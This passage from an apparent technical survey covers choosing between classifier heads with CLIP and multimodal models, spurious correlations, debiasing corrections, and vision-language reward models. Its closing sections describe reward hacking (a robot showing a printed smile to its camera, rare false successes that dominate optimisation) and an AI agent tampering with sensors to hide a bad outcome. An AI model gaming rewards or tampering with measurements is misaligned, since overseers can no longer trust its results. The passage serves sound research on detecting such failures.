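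Radford and colleagues anticipated this problem in the original CLIP paper. They reasoned that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit correlations found only in the evaluation data, since it has not trained on that data, but they warned in a footnote that it can still exploit spurious correlations shared between its pretraining data and the evaluation data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warned that large pretrained models can introduce biases from their pretraining data, but noted that diverse data can make them more robust to correlations found in only part of that data.

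### Shortcuts that CLIP does not share

Radford and colleagues' reasoning suggests that CLIP should be a good selector when the shortcut is specific to the labelled collection, and their results support this. They compared zero-shot CLIP with standard ImageNet models on seven collections of natural photographs that differ from ImageNet. CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the other collections by up to 75%. When they trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet labels, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly. The classifier had apparently learned something from the labels that was useful only on ImageNet.

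Dreyer and colleagues found such a shortcut in a simple classifier trained to tell melanomas from other skin lesions, using embeddings from a CLIP model for skin photographs. The classifier treated a red hue as evidence against melanoma. When they added red to the images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. A selector that used text would have no obvious reason to link "melanoma" with the absence of a reddish background. However, the experiment did not test this directly, because it measured how trained classifiers, rather than text prompts, performed on altered images.

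CLIP also mostly avoids the gender shortcut in CelebA's blond-hair task. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) left CelebA out of their evaluation in *Debiasing CLIP* because they found no significant gender bias in zero-shot CLIP there. Ye and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies between 68.9% and 80.2% for five models. Since every group is well above 50%, any of these models would choose a perfect hair detector over a perfect gender detector, whatever the mix of images on which the two detectors disagree. Ordinary training did far worse in the Clarify experiments, so the problem came from the labels and not the text prompts.

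Waterbirds limits how far this can be generalised, because text prompts do not avoid the shortcut of using a bird's background. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) reports zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, compared with 72.3% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same embeddings. The comparison favours the classifier, which could learn from the 240 images in the original training data where bird and background conflict.

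Whether the selector shares a shortcut probably depends on where the correlation comes from. A correlation that exists in the world, such as ducks on lakes, will probably appear in web captions, but one that comes from how a dataset was assembled, such as a red hue in one clinic's photographs, is unlikely to. Before relying on a selector, a user could therefore search a large collection of captioned pictures for the class name and see whether the suspected shortcut is common in the results. This check is rough, but it requires no labels.

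### Shared errors in newer multimodal models

Newer multimodal models can answer questions and follow instructions, but familiar associations can still mislead them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a benchmark of such cases. For example, a model shown a person holding an umbrella in bright sunshine may answer that it is raining.

The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the answer the same. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when the feature was present.

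Yang and colleagues tested fifteen models on three sets of questions. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Model | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1 | 42.9 | 78.8 |
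| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's low score on the original pictures means little, because the questions were chosen from those it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative. All of them were below chance, whereas models whose errors were unrelated to GPT-4o's should have done about as well as on ordinary questions. Difficulty alone would lower accuracy only towards chance, so the below-chance scores suggest that the same features led models from several developers to wrong answers.

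The generated pictures are easier, and some models did better than chance on them. But three of the models were used in choosing which cases to keep, which makes their scores on these pictures look worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were not used in that selection, and they were still about 35 to 41 points less accurate than on ordinary questions. The two sets contain different questions, so some of this gap could reflect other differences between them.

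A warning in the prompt helped somewhat. In a separate run, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when it was asked to describe potentially misleading features first and then answer without relying on them. Simply asking it to reason step by step raised accuracy to 25.0%. A multimodal model may therefore be a better selector if the user tells it to watch for shortcuts, but in this test the warning brought GPT-4o only to about the level of guessing.

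Conflict accuracy for a pair of heads could be higher than these figures. Yang and colleagues looked for cases that mislead models, whereas a disagreement set contains every conflict, including easy ones. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The exact percentages are less relevant here than the evidence that models from several developers share errors.

### Whether more selectors help

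If one selector might share a shortcut with a head, taking a majority vote of several selectors can help, provided their errors are independent and each is right more than half the time. Eleven selectors with independent errors that are each right on 60% of the conflicts give a correct majority on 75% of them. If each is right on only 40%, the majority is correct on 25%, so voting does worse than a single selector.

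Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of voting when the selectors are above one half. Suppose that $n$ selectors have the same error rate and that the errors of any two have correlation $r$. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single selector's error, coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, then the share of wrong votes on an input has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right].$$

Independent selectors would give $\sigma^2/n$. The group therefore varies as much as a smaller number of independent selectors, namely

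$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

Ten selectors with $r=0.6$ count as about 1.6 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above $1/r$, or about 1.7. This number describes only how much the vote varies. If the average vote is on the wrong side of one half, adding more selectors like these won't correct it.

Two papers from 2025 suggest that the correlation between language models can be substantial. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to have more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it cannot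 be used as $r$ in the formula. With two classes, it would be 100% even if the errors were independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measured how much models' mistakes overlap after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A selector that prefers a head with the same shortcut does something very similar, although the study concerned language models, not heads. The study also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, so replacing an old selector with several of the best current ones might raise both $a$ and $r$.

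*FairerCLIP* compared more than 100 public versions of CLIP on CFD, a collection of face photographs. Most had low accuracy in the worst group, and several were near zero, regardless of their size or training data. A user who picked ten of these models could easily get ten selectors with the same weakness.

A vote among the four versions tested by Peng and colleagues would help on Waterbirds, where three would choose the bird head and overrule the one that makes the mistake. It would not help on UrbanCars pictures where only the background conflicts, because all four would choose the background head. All four learned from the same collection of captioned pictures, so their agreement adds little evidence that the user meant the background.

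Unanimity can even be a reason for doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that all available selectors share a shortcut that makes them choose the wrong head, and that otherwise each independently chooses the right head 90% of the time. If the user initially considers both heads equally likely, a single selector's choice has a 72% chance of being right. This rises to 74% if three selectors agree, but falls to 58% if ten agree. Ten independent selectors would be unlikely to agree completely, so their agreement is partly evidence of a common shortcut. A contrary label from one person who is right on 95% of the conflicts would outweigh all ten votes, reducing the probability that the selectors had chosen the right head to about 7%.

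## Correcting a selector and what each correction assumes

Adding more selectors helps little if they all share the same shortcut. A user can instead try to correct one selector to reduce the shortcut's influence on its predictions. Researchers developed the main corrections to improve CLIP's zero-shot predictions, but a user could apply the same methods when using CLIP to choose between heads. Choosing between heads is less demanding, because a worst-group accuracy above 50% is enough to choose correctly between two accurate ones.

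A correction also requires choosing which feature to suppress. Some methods use a language model to name the feature, others ask the user, and a few rely on a statistical pattern in CLIP's outputs.

### Asking a language model to name the shortcut

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, present RoboShot, which needs only a description of the task. For Waterbirds, it asks a language model, "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" Suppose the answer is "water background" and "land background". The difference between the embeddings of these two phrases gives a direction $b$, and RoboShot removes the part of the picture's embedding $u$ that lies along it:

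$$u\leftarrow u-\frac{\langle u,b\rangle}{\langle b,b\rangle}\,b.$$

RoboShot's second question is about the true characteristics of the two classes, such as a short or long beak. The method turns the answer into another direction and doubles the picture's component along it.

Adila and colleagues illustrate the removal with a landbird photographed over water. Each embedding has two numbers. The first is positive for water and negative for land, and the second is positive for a landbird and negative for a waterbird. The picture is $(0.7,0.3)$, with the background more prominent than the bird. The description "waterbird" is $(0.4,-0.6)$ and "landbird" is $(-0.4,0.6)$, because CLIP associates each kind of bird with its usual background. The picture's similarity is $0.28-0.18=0.10$ to "waterbird" and $-0.10$ to "landbird", so CLIP misclassifies it as a waterbird. Removing the picture's component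 along $b=(0.9,0.1)$, a slightly inaccurate background direction, leaves about $(-0.02,0.22)$. The similarities become $-0.14$ and $0.14$, so CLIP now correctly predicts a landbird despite the error in $b$.

On Waterbirds, RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 27.9% to 54.4%. Removing the unwanted direction alone raised it to 50.4%, while strengthening the wanted direction alone raised it to only 30.2%. But with ALIGN, another vision-language model, RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%.

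The result also depends on which language model names the shortcut. ChatGPT's answers gave the 54.4%, while answers from three weaker models gave between 32.4% and 39.9%. On PACS, a set of images of objects in four visual styles, correcting with any of the three weaker models' answers gave lower worst-group accuracy than no correction.

A language model may also fail to name the shortcut. Yeo and colleagues tested RoboShot on generated pictures of men and women in different occupations. For the ten occupations where ViT-B/16's accuracy differed most between the sexes, RoboShot reduced the gap from 74.0 to 65.2 points. They suggest that safeguards kept the language model from naming gender as a source of bias.

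Asking a language model for relevant features can also produce shortcuts. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, found that a language model asked what a mountain bike looks like mentioned trees and a road as well as wheels. They judged 6.06% of the attributes in one existing method's lists to be shortcuts. Telling the language model to focus on the object itself lowered this only to 5.76%. Removing the shortcuts by hand raised accuracy on new categories from 66.07% to 67.69%. Tian and colleagues call an attribute spurious if it tends to accompany the object but isn't part of it. This definition assumes that the user wants to classify the object.

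### Telling the selector what to ignore

In *PerceptionCLIP*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2023) add possible contexts to the class descriptions. For a waterbird on land, CLIP can compare "a photo of a waterbird, on land" with "a photo of a landbird, on land". The background fits both descriptions about equally well, so the difference between their scores should come mainly from the bird. Since the context of a picture is usually unknown, CLIP first estimates the probability $\hat p(z\mid x)$ of each context $z$ and then averages over them:

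$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_z p(c\mid x,z)\,\hat p(z\mid x).$$

Someone has to supply the list of contexts, and the choice affects accuracy. An and colleagues wrote some lists by hand and used a language model for others. With only "on land" and "on water", worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.3% to 66.1% for ViT-B/32, barely changed for ViT-L/14, and fell from 26.8% to 16.1% for ViT-B/16. A longer list, with entries such as "in forest", raised accuracy to 61.1% for ViT-L/14 and 41.1% for ViT-B/16.

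Part of the benefit may be unrelated to context. When An and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures, for example by rotating or blurring them, naming the alteration in the prompt raised accuracy by 1.16 points on average, while adding a random string of characters raised it by 0.64 points.

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, also start from descriptions of the backgrounds, but they use them to change the picture's embedding. Their method, TIE, shifts all pictures with the same background by the same amount. Let $v_a$ be the embedding of "a photo with a water background", scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_a$ the average of $\langle u,v_a\rangle$ over the pictures with that background. Each of those pictures then moves to

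$$u\leftarrow u-\lambda_a v_a.$$

RoboShot's projection removes all variation along the chosen direction, including useful variation if the direction is slightly wrong. A shift instead preserves the differences between pictures with the same background. In a simplified model with normally distributed features, Lu and colleagues found that RoboShot had higher worst-group accuracy than the shift only when RoboShot's direction was almost exact.

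TIE requires the true background of every picture. The variant TIE* has CLIP infer the backgrounds from the descriptions, but it applies the wrong shift whenever CLIP gets a background wrong. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.8% for TIE and 61.6% for TIE*. With ViT-B/32, a small network trained on 1,000 labelled backgrounds nearly closed the gap between the two methods.

A person can also use TextSpan's phrases to decide which of CLIP's attention heads to switch off. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, this raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 61.8%.

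### Looking for a statistical sign of the shortcut

SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut. It puts the class names into 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a", and gives each template $j$ a separation score for each picture:

$$\sigma_j(x)=\max_c\cos(u(x),v(t_{c,j}))-\min_c\cos(u(x),v(t_{c,j})).$$

Here $t_{c,j}$ is template $j$ with the name of class $c$ filled in. SAGE then classifies the picture using the template with the highest score. Ye and colleagues argue that a shortcut brings the class scores closer together, so a large separation indicates less bias.

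The argument has a gap, because a shortcut can also produce a large separation. In their proof that a shortcut can cause a wrong prediction, Ye and colleagues take the probability of the true class to be close to zero, which would make the separation large. Invented numbers for an unsmiling face with HAPPY written across it illustrate the problem. With one template, the expression favours "sad" by 0.03 and the word favours "happy" by 0.02, so CLIP correctly predicts "sad" by a margin of 0.01. With another, the expression favours "sad" by 0.02 and the word favours "happy" by 0.06, so CLIP wrongly predicts "happy" by a margin of 0.04. SAGE would use the second template because its separation is larger.

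SAGE still helped in most of the experiments. Across five models, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. But picking a template at random already gave 40.1% on Waterbirds, and for ResNet-50 a random template did better than SAGE (45.8% compared with 41.3%). Ye and colleagues found that templates with higher separation scores tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, but they measured this on CelebA, where CLIP relies little on the shortcut.

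Yeo and colleagues use CLIP's mistakes to find the shortcut. They measure how much each attention head contributes to the choice between classes, and compare the conflicts that CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. If $V_k$ is the share of the total contribution that comes from attention head $k$, the method treats that attention head as a carrier of the shortcut when

$$V_k^{\text{wrong}}-V_k^{\text{right}}>\gamma,$$

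where $\gamma$ is a small threshold. It replaces the output of these attention heads with their average over all pictures, so they no longer respond to the background. Attention heads that matter more when CLIP is right are treated as carriers of the class, and the method strengthens them using visual differences that a language model lists. The paper's example of such differences is "water background" and "land background". This may be a slip, but strengthening those features would bring the shortcut back.

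Somebody has to label the conflicts with the intended class to know which ones CLIP gets wrong. The Waterbirds pictures used to locate the attention heads included 240 conflicts, and Yeo and colleagues report that 20% of the labels were enough, which would be about 48 conflicts. Lee and colleagues usually needed only 16 labels to choose between two DivDis heads. Anyone with enough labels to correct CLIP this way could therefore choose a DivDis head directly.

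When Yeo and colleagues reused the shortcut carriers from Waterbirds on a set of animal photographs that also tests for background bias, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. The correction might be worth the effort if it carried over better to other tasks.

### How much the corrections help

All five papers tested ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Each of the last five columns in the table contains results from one paper. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent. The PerceptionCLIP paper's result is for the longer list of backgrounds.

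| Correction | What identifies the shortcut | RoboShot paper | PerceptionCLIP paper | TIE paper | SAGE paper | Attention-head paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 / 88.7 | 44.6 / 90.6 | 31.9 / 83.7 | 27.6 / 88.6 | 44.5 / 72.3 |
| RoboShot | Language model | 45.2 / 79.9 | – | 45.2 / 64.4 | 48.1 / 79.8 | 70.5 / 79.0 |
| PerceptionCLIP | List of contexts | – | 61.1 / 87.7 | 54.1 / 86.7 | – | – |
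| TIE* | Background descriptions | – | – | 61.6 / 79.0 | 39.1 / 87.6 | – |
| TIE | Descriptions and a background label for every picture | – | – | 78.8 / 84.1 | – | – |
| SAGE | Separation score | – | – | – | 47.8 / 90.2 | – |
| Attention-head correction | Labelled conflicts | – | – | – | – | 74.6 / 84.1 |

Each correction improved on the uncorrected model in the same paper, but comparisons between papers are unreliable. The uncorrected results differ by up to 17 points, about as much as many of the gains, possibly because the papers used different weights or prompts. Yeo and colleagues, for instance, used weights from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. Differences between papers matter for choosing a head. With TIE*, the 61.6% that Lu and colleagues measured is high enough to guarantee that CLIP chooses an accurate bird head over an accurate background head, but the 39.1% that Ye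 and colleagues measured is not.

The results for other backbones are less encouraging. With ResNet-50, Lu and colleagues found that RoboShot lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 35.4% to 26.6%, and TIE* lowered it to 34.1%. They suggest that the direction computed from text doesn't match the background's direction in that model's image embeddings.

On CelebA, the corrections that Lu and colleagues tested with ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy from 73.4% to between 76.7% and 84.6%. But CLIP needed no correction to choose a head on that dataset.

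### When the writing is the target

The obvious correction on HappyFaces is to remove the influence of the writing, but whether this helps depends on what the user wants. Suppose the first number in each embedding now represents the word, positive for HAPPY, and the second the expression, positive for a smile. An unsmiling face with HAPPY written across it has the embedding $(0.7,-0.3)$. The description "happy" has the embedding $(0.4,0.6)$, and "sad" has the opposite, $(-0.4,-0.6)$. The face's similarity to "happy" is 0.10, so CLIP predicts "happy", as the word reader does.

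Removing the writing leaves $(0,-0.3)$, with a similarity of −0.18, and CLIP now agrees with the smile detector. Removing the expression instead leaves $(0.7,0)$, with a similarity of 0.28, and CLIP agrees with the word reader even more clearly. Both removals use the same formula. Removing the writing is a correction for a user who wants to recognise emotions, but it makes a correct selector wrong for a user who wants to read text. A smiling training picture with HAPPY across it is classified correctly after either removal, so the training labels can't be used to choose between them.

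The other methods also require a choice between the words and the expressions. A user of PerceptionCLIP or TIE could list either as the context. Given only the class names "happy" and "sad", RoboShot's language model would probably label the writing irrelevant, but that answer would reflect the model's default odds. SAGE would treat two users identically if they supplied the same class names. In the attention-head method, the class labels on images where the words and expressions conflict determine which concept is used, but the user has already chosen the concept by assigning those labels.

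A correction can still be useful once the user has decided. CLIP may treat "ignore any writing" as part of a caption, whereas removing a direction from the embedding carries out the instruction. On HappyFaces, though, the removal could also take out part of the expression, because "the word happy" and "a happy person" probably have similar embeddings.

### Checks that do not assume the answer

A user can test whether a selector and a head rely on the same feature without first deciding whether that feature is a shortcut, for example by editing the pictures so that only one feature changes. On HappyFaces, the user could start with equal numbers of all four combinations of expression and word, swap the word on each face, and run the selector and both heads again. The user could then do the same with the expression, using an image editor or photographs of the same people with both expressions.

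As an invented example, suppose that swapping the word changes CLIP's answer to match the new word on 60% of the faces, and swapping the expression changes it to match the new expression on 25%. If no answers change the other way, the average effects are 0.60 for the word and 0.25 for the expression. On evenly balanced conflicts, the smile detector's lead is therefore $0.25-0.60=-0.35$, and CLIP would choose the word reader. Whether that is the right choice depends on whether the user wants to recognise emotions or read text. Because editing can leave traces that affect the predictions, the user should also erase some words and put the same words back, which should not change CLIP's answers.

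Another check is to repeat the selection with a description of the other feature. "A photo of a smiling person" and "a photo with the word HAPPY on it" should lead to different heads. If CLIP chooses the same head for both, one choice must be wrong, even if the user doesn't know what either head learned. If it chooses different heads, both choices could still be wrong, but only if CLIP matches each feature to the wrong head.

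In a related experiment, Yeo and colleagues had CLIP classify the backgrounds of Waterbirds pictures instead of the birds. A different attention head then contributed most. Switching off the attention heads found in this task harmed background classification much more than switching off the shortcut carriers from the bird task did. Yeo and colleagues concluded that those shortcut carriers represent the association between birds and backgrounds, not the background itself. The experiment did not involve choosing between heads, but it shows that reversing the task can reveal how a model uses a feature.

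A user can also compare selectors whose training data are unlikely to contain the same correlation. For HappyFaces, one might compare CLIP with a model trained to recognise expressions in photographs without any writing. If they choose different heads, at least one of them isn't following the description. Agreement is weaker evidence, since the two may still share a shortcut. A text-recognition program could also identify the head that reads the words, because that head will match the program's output on nearly every conflict, but it can't determine whether the user wants that head.

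If a check fails, the procedure should abstain and ask a person, even if one head has a clear lead. Suppose a selector would choose correctly in 80 of 100 tasks, and the checks flag 15 of the 20 wrong choices and 10 of the 80 right ones. The procedure then makes 75 choices, of which 70 (93%) are right, and passes the other 25 tasks to a person.

### Combining a selector with a human label

The person's label doesn't have to replace the selector's evidence. Suppose the selector favours the wrong head by 4 to 1, and a person who makes mistakes on 5% of conflicts labels one conflict correctly. If both heads are accurate, the label multiplies the odds for the intended head by $0.95/0.05=19$:

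$$\frac{P(\text{intended head})}{P(\text{wrong head})}=\frac14\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}=\frac{19}{4}.$$

The probability of the intended head is now 19/23, or about 83%. Counting cases gives the same figure. Out of 100 tasks in which the selector gives odds of 4 to 1, it favours the right head in 80 and the wrong one in 20. The label contradicts the selector by mistake in 4 of the 80 and correctly in 19 of the 20, so it is right in 19 of the 23 contradictions. A second, independent label for the intended head would raise the probability to about 99%.

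A less accurate head makes the label less informative. If the head that learned the intended concept is right on 90% of the conflicts, a label matches its prediction 86% of the time. The factor of 19 then falls to about 6, and the probability after one label is only 61%.

The calculation assumes that the selector's odds are *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives odds of 4 to 1, the head it favours is the intended one in 80% of such tasks. Agreement with one head on 80 of 100 conflicts does not establish calibration, because all 80 matches could come from one shared shortcut. Estimating calibration requires a record of similar tasks where someone knows which head was right. An overconfident selector can override a correct label. If it gave odds of 99 to 1 for the wrong head, one correct label would raise the probability of the intended head to only 16%. A cautious user could cap the selector's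 odds low enough that one or two labels can outweigh them.

The other assumption is that, once the intended concept is fixed, the person's errors are independent of the selector's. They may not be, since large lettering could also mislead someone labelling faces in a hurry. Shared errors do the most harm when the label and the selector agree. With independent errors, the two agree in 77 of the 100 tasks and are both wrong in only one of those. If all five of the person's errors fell on tasks where the selector was also wrong, the two would agree in 85 tasks and both be wrong in five of those. It helps if the person labels the picture before seeing which head the selector chose.

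## When the chosen concept becomes a system's goal

So far, the chosen classifier has only sorted existing pictures. A user might instead want it to supply the *reward* for another system. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each result, and adjusts the system's behaviour to get higher numbers. For example, a household robot could receive a reward whenever a smile detector finds a smiling person in the robot's camera image.

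The agreement procedure tests the smile detector on existing photographs. The robot, however, affects what its camera records, and training strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, such as holding a printed photograph of a smile in front of the lens. A detector could be right about every face in the disagreement set and still reward this behaviour.

### How a rare error comes to dominate

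Suppose a system acts at random. Of every 10,000 outcomes, 1,000 are real successes with scores between 0.90 and 0.99, 8,999 are failures with low scores, and one is a false success, a failure with a score of 0.999. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels 99.99% of the outcomes correctly. If an algorithm generates $n$ random outcomes and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps a false success whenever the $n$ outcomes include at least one false success. The probability of this is $1-(1-10^{-4})^n$.

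| Outcomes searched | Keeps a real success | Keeps a false success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Searching through 100 outcomes helps a great deal, and the classifier looks like an excellent reward, but searching through 100,000 almost guarantees failure. Testing the classifier on 1,000 random outcomes would probably not reveal the danger, because there is a 90% chance that none of them would be a false success.

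The result depends on the false success scoring higher than the real ones. If it scored 0.85, more searching would make the algorithm less likely to keep it. A classifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, and the inputs with the highest scores matter most. A yes-or-no reward gives real and false successes the same score, but a false one can still earn more if it takes fewer steps. If each step subtracts 0.01 from a reward of 1, a real success that takes 20 steps earns 0.80 and a false one that takes 5 steps earns 0.95.

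A user who has several classifier heads can avoid relying on just one. Suppose a system divides ten units of effort between making people smile and printing HAPPY on pictures, and each head's reward, $R_1$ or $R_2$, equals the effort spent on its feature. Maximising $\log R_1+\log R_2$ splits the effort equally, so half of it goes to the concept the user intended, whichever that was. If the user chose the wrong head instead, none would. But combining the rewards does not protect against errors that the heads share. For example, both would accept a printed photograph of a smiling person with HAPPY across it.

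### CLIP as a reward function

CLIP can also supply the reward itself, without a separate head. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to take up poses, each described in one sentence. If $x_s$ is a picture of the robot in state $s$ and $t$ is a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the reward is the cosine similarity

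$$R(s)=\cos\left(u(x_s),v(t)\right).$$

The robot learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at "hands on hips" in 64% of runs, and at "standing on one leg" and "arms crossed" in none. One of the researchers judged 100 runs per pose and counted a run as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. "Hands on hips" and "arms crossed" look much like ordinary standing, and CLIP may not have been able to distinguish them from it.

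For each pose, they evaluated the version of the robot with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs. So for the five successful poses, the version that scored highest under optimisation also behaved as intended. This is better evidence for CLIP as a reward than its accuracy on a fixed set of pictures would be.

Success also depended on how realistic the pictures looked. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in 36% of runs. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%.

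The effect of model size shows how little a fixed test can reveal about training. Rocamonde and colleagues compared each version of CLIP with human labels on a fixed collection of robot states, using the EPIC distance. For tasks with a single goal it comes to

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between CLIP's reward and the human labels. The distance fell smoothly as the models got larger. Yet with any of the three smaller versions the robot never learned to kneel, and with the largest it succeeded in every run. The smooth improvement gave no warning of where the jump would come.

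They also tried a correction similar to the ones that remove a shortcut from CLIP's embeddings, but the user doesn't have to name a shortcut. The user adds a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", and the method partly removes whatever in the picture's embedding doesn't lie along the line between the neutral description and the goal. The removal is only partial because the line may miss something that matters for the task. This correction brought the kneeling reward closer to the human labels, especially for smaller models.

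Rocamonde and colleagues call these rewards remarkably robust when the model is large enough, but they leave robustness against optimisation pressure to future work and advise independent monitoring of any system trained this way. A simulated body in an empty scene probably has few ways to look successful on camera without doing the task, so their successes may not carry over to a robot that can move objects around.

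### False successes in later reward models

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) distinguishes false positives, where a vision-language model rewards unintended behaviour, from false negatives, where it fails to reward correct behaviour. False positives were more common and did more damage to learning. As in the example above, a false positive gives the system something wrong to learn, rather than just slowing its learning down.

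Newer models still make both mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) examined Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained on robotics data and designed partly to estimate progress on a task. In one video, a robot pulled a drawer open, but the model gave it only 2 out of 5. In another, the model gave a robot 5 out of 5 for placing a toy monkey on a towel, though the robot was still holding the monkey above it. A person would easily catch either mistake. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model is wrong.

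Requiring more confidence can reduce false positives. *VLAW* (2026) used a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, to decide from 16 video frames whether a robot had succeeded. The model's yes-or-no answers were too optimistic, so *VLAW* counted a success only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled runs. But 40 runs are too few to reveal much about rare errors, since even zero mistakes in 40 would be compatible with an error rate of about 7%. A threshold also removes only low-confidence false positives. In the numerical example, the false success would pass any threshold that a real success passed.

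### Masked IRL: an instruction that explains a demonstration

A person can also teach a robot a goal by demonstrating it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. Much like labels, demonstrations can fit more than one goal. If a demonstration shows a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop and close to a person, the user might want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay near the person, or both.

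Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use a language model to decide which parts of a demonstration matter. Nineteen numbers describe the state of the robot arm and its surroundings. GPT-4o reads the instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", and gives each number $j$ a mask value $m^{(j)}$ of 1 if it is relevant and 0 if not. Training then penalises the learned reward $r$ for depending on irrelevant numbers:

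$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j}\left(1-m^{(j)}\right)\left|r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\right|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, the first sum runs over the states in a demonstration, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to number $j$. The full objective adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, to the ordinary loss for fitting the demonstrations. If the mask wrongly marks a number as irrelevant, the penalty discourages the reward from using it but doesn't prevent it. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but any mistake by the language model would then delete information that the reward needs.

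In simulation, the user could want the mug close to or far from the table, the person and the laptop, and could have similar preferences about the person's face and the mug's angle. Each of these five features could also be irrelevant, which gives $3^5-1=242$ possible preferences. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward favoured the better of two paths. On this measure, Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that only gave the instruction to the reward model as an extra input, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations.

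Some instructions were deliberately incomplete, such as "Stay away". GPT-5 suggested what the person had meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. For example, if the demonstrated path bends away from a table, the person probably meant "Stay away from the table". The suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, in a test with only six preferences. The results table shows how well the masks then matched the truly relevant numbers.

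| Instruction | Marked numbers that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified by GPT-5 | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarifying the instruction removed many irrelevant numbers but also a few relevant ones. Even with a clear instruction, about a fifth of the marked numbers were irrelevant, and the penalty did nothing to keep the reward from depending on them.

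Hwang and colleagues also tested the learned rewards under some optimisation. Using demonstrations on a real robot arm, they picked the test path with the highest learned reward and compared its true reward with that of the best path. The average shortfall was 44.8% smaller than the earlier method's with GPT-4o's masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. However, the search covered only existing paths, so it resembles the upper rows of the first table more than a search that can generate new movements.

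### Identifying the right head without language

Knowing how the data arise can sometimes replace the description. ACE trains heads to disagree on selected inputs, and Daniels and colleagues tested it on *measurement tampering detection*. For example, sensors might report whether a diamond is still in a vault. The sensors are always right on trusted data, so "the diamond is there" and "every sensor says it is there" fit the labels equally well. On untrusted data, an AI agent may have tampered with the sensors to hide a bad outcome.

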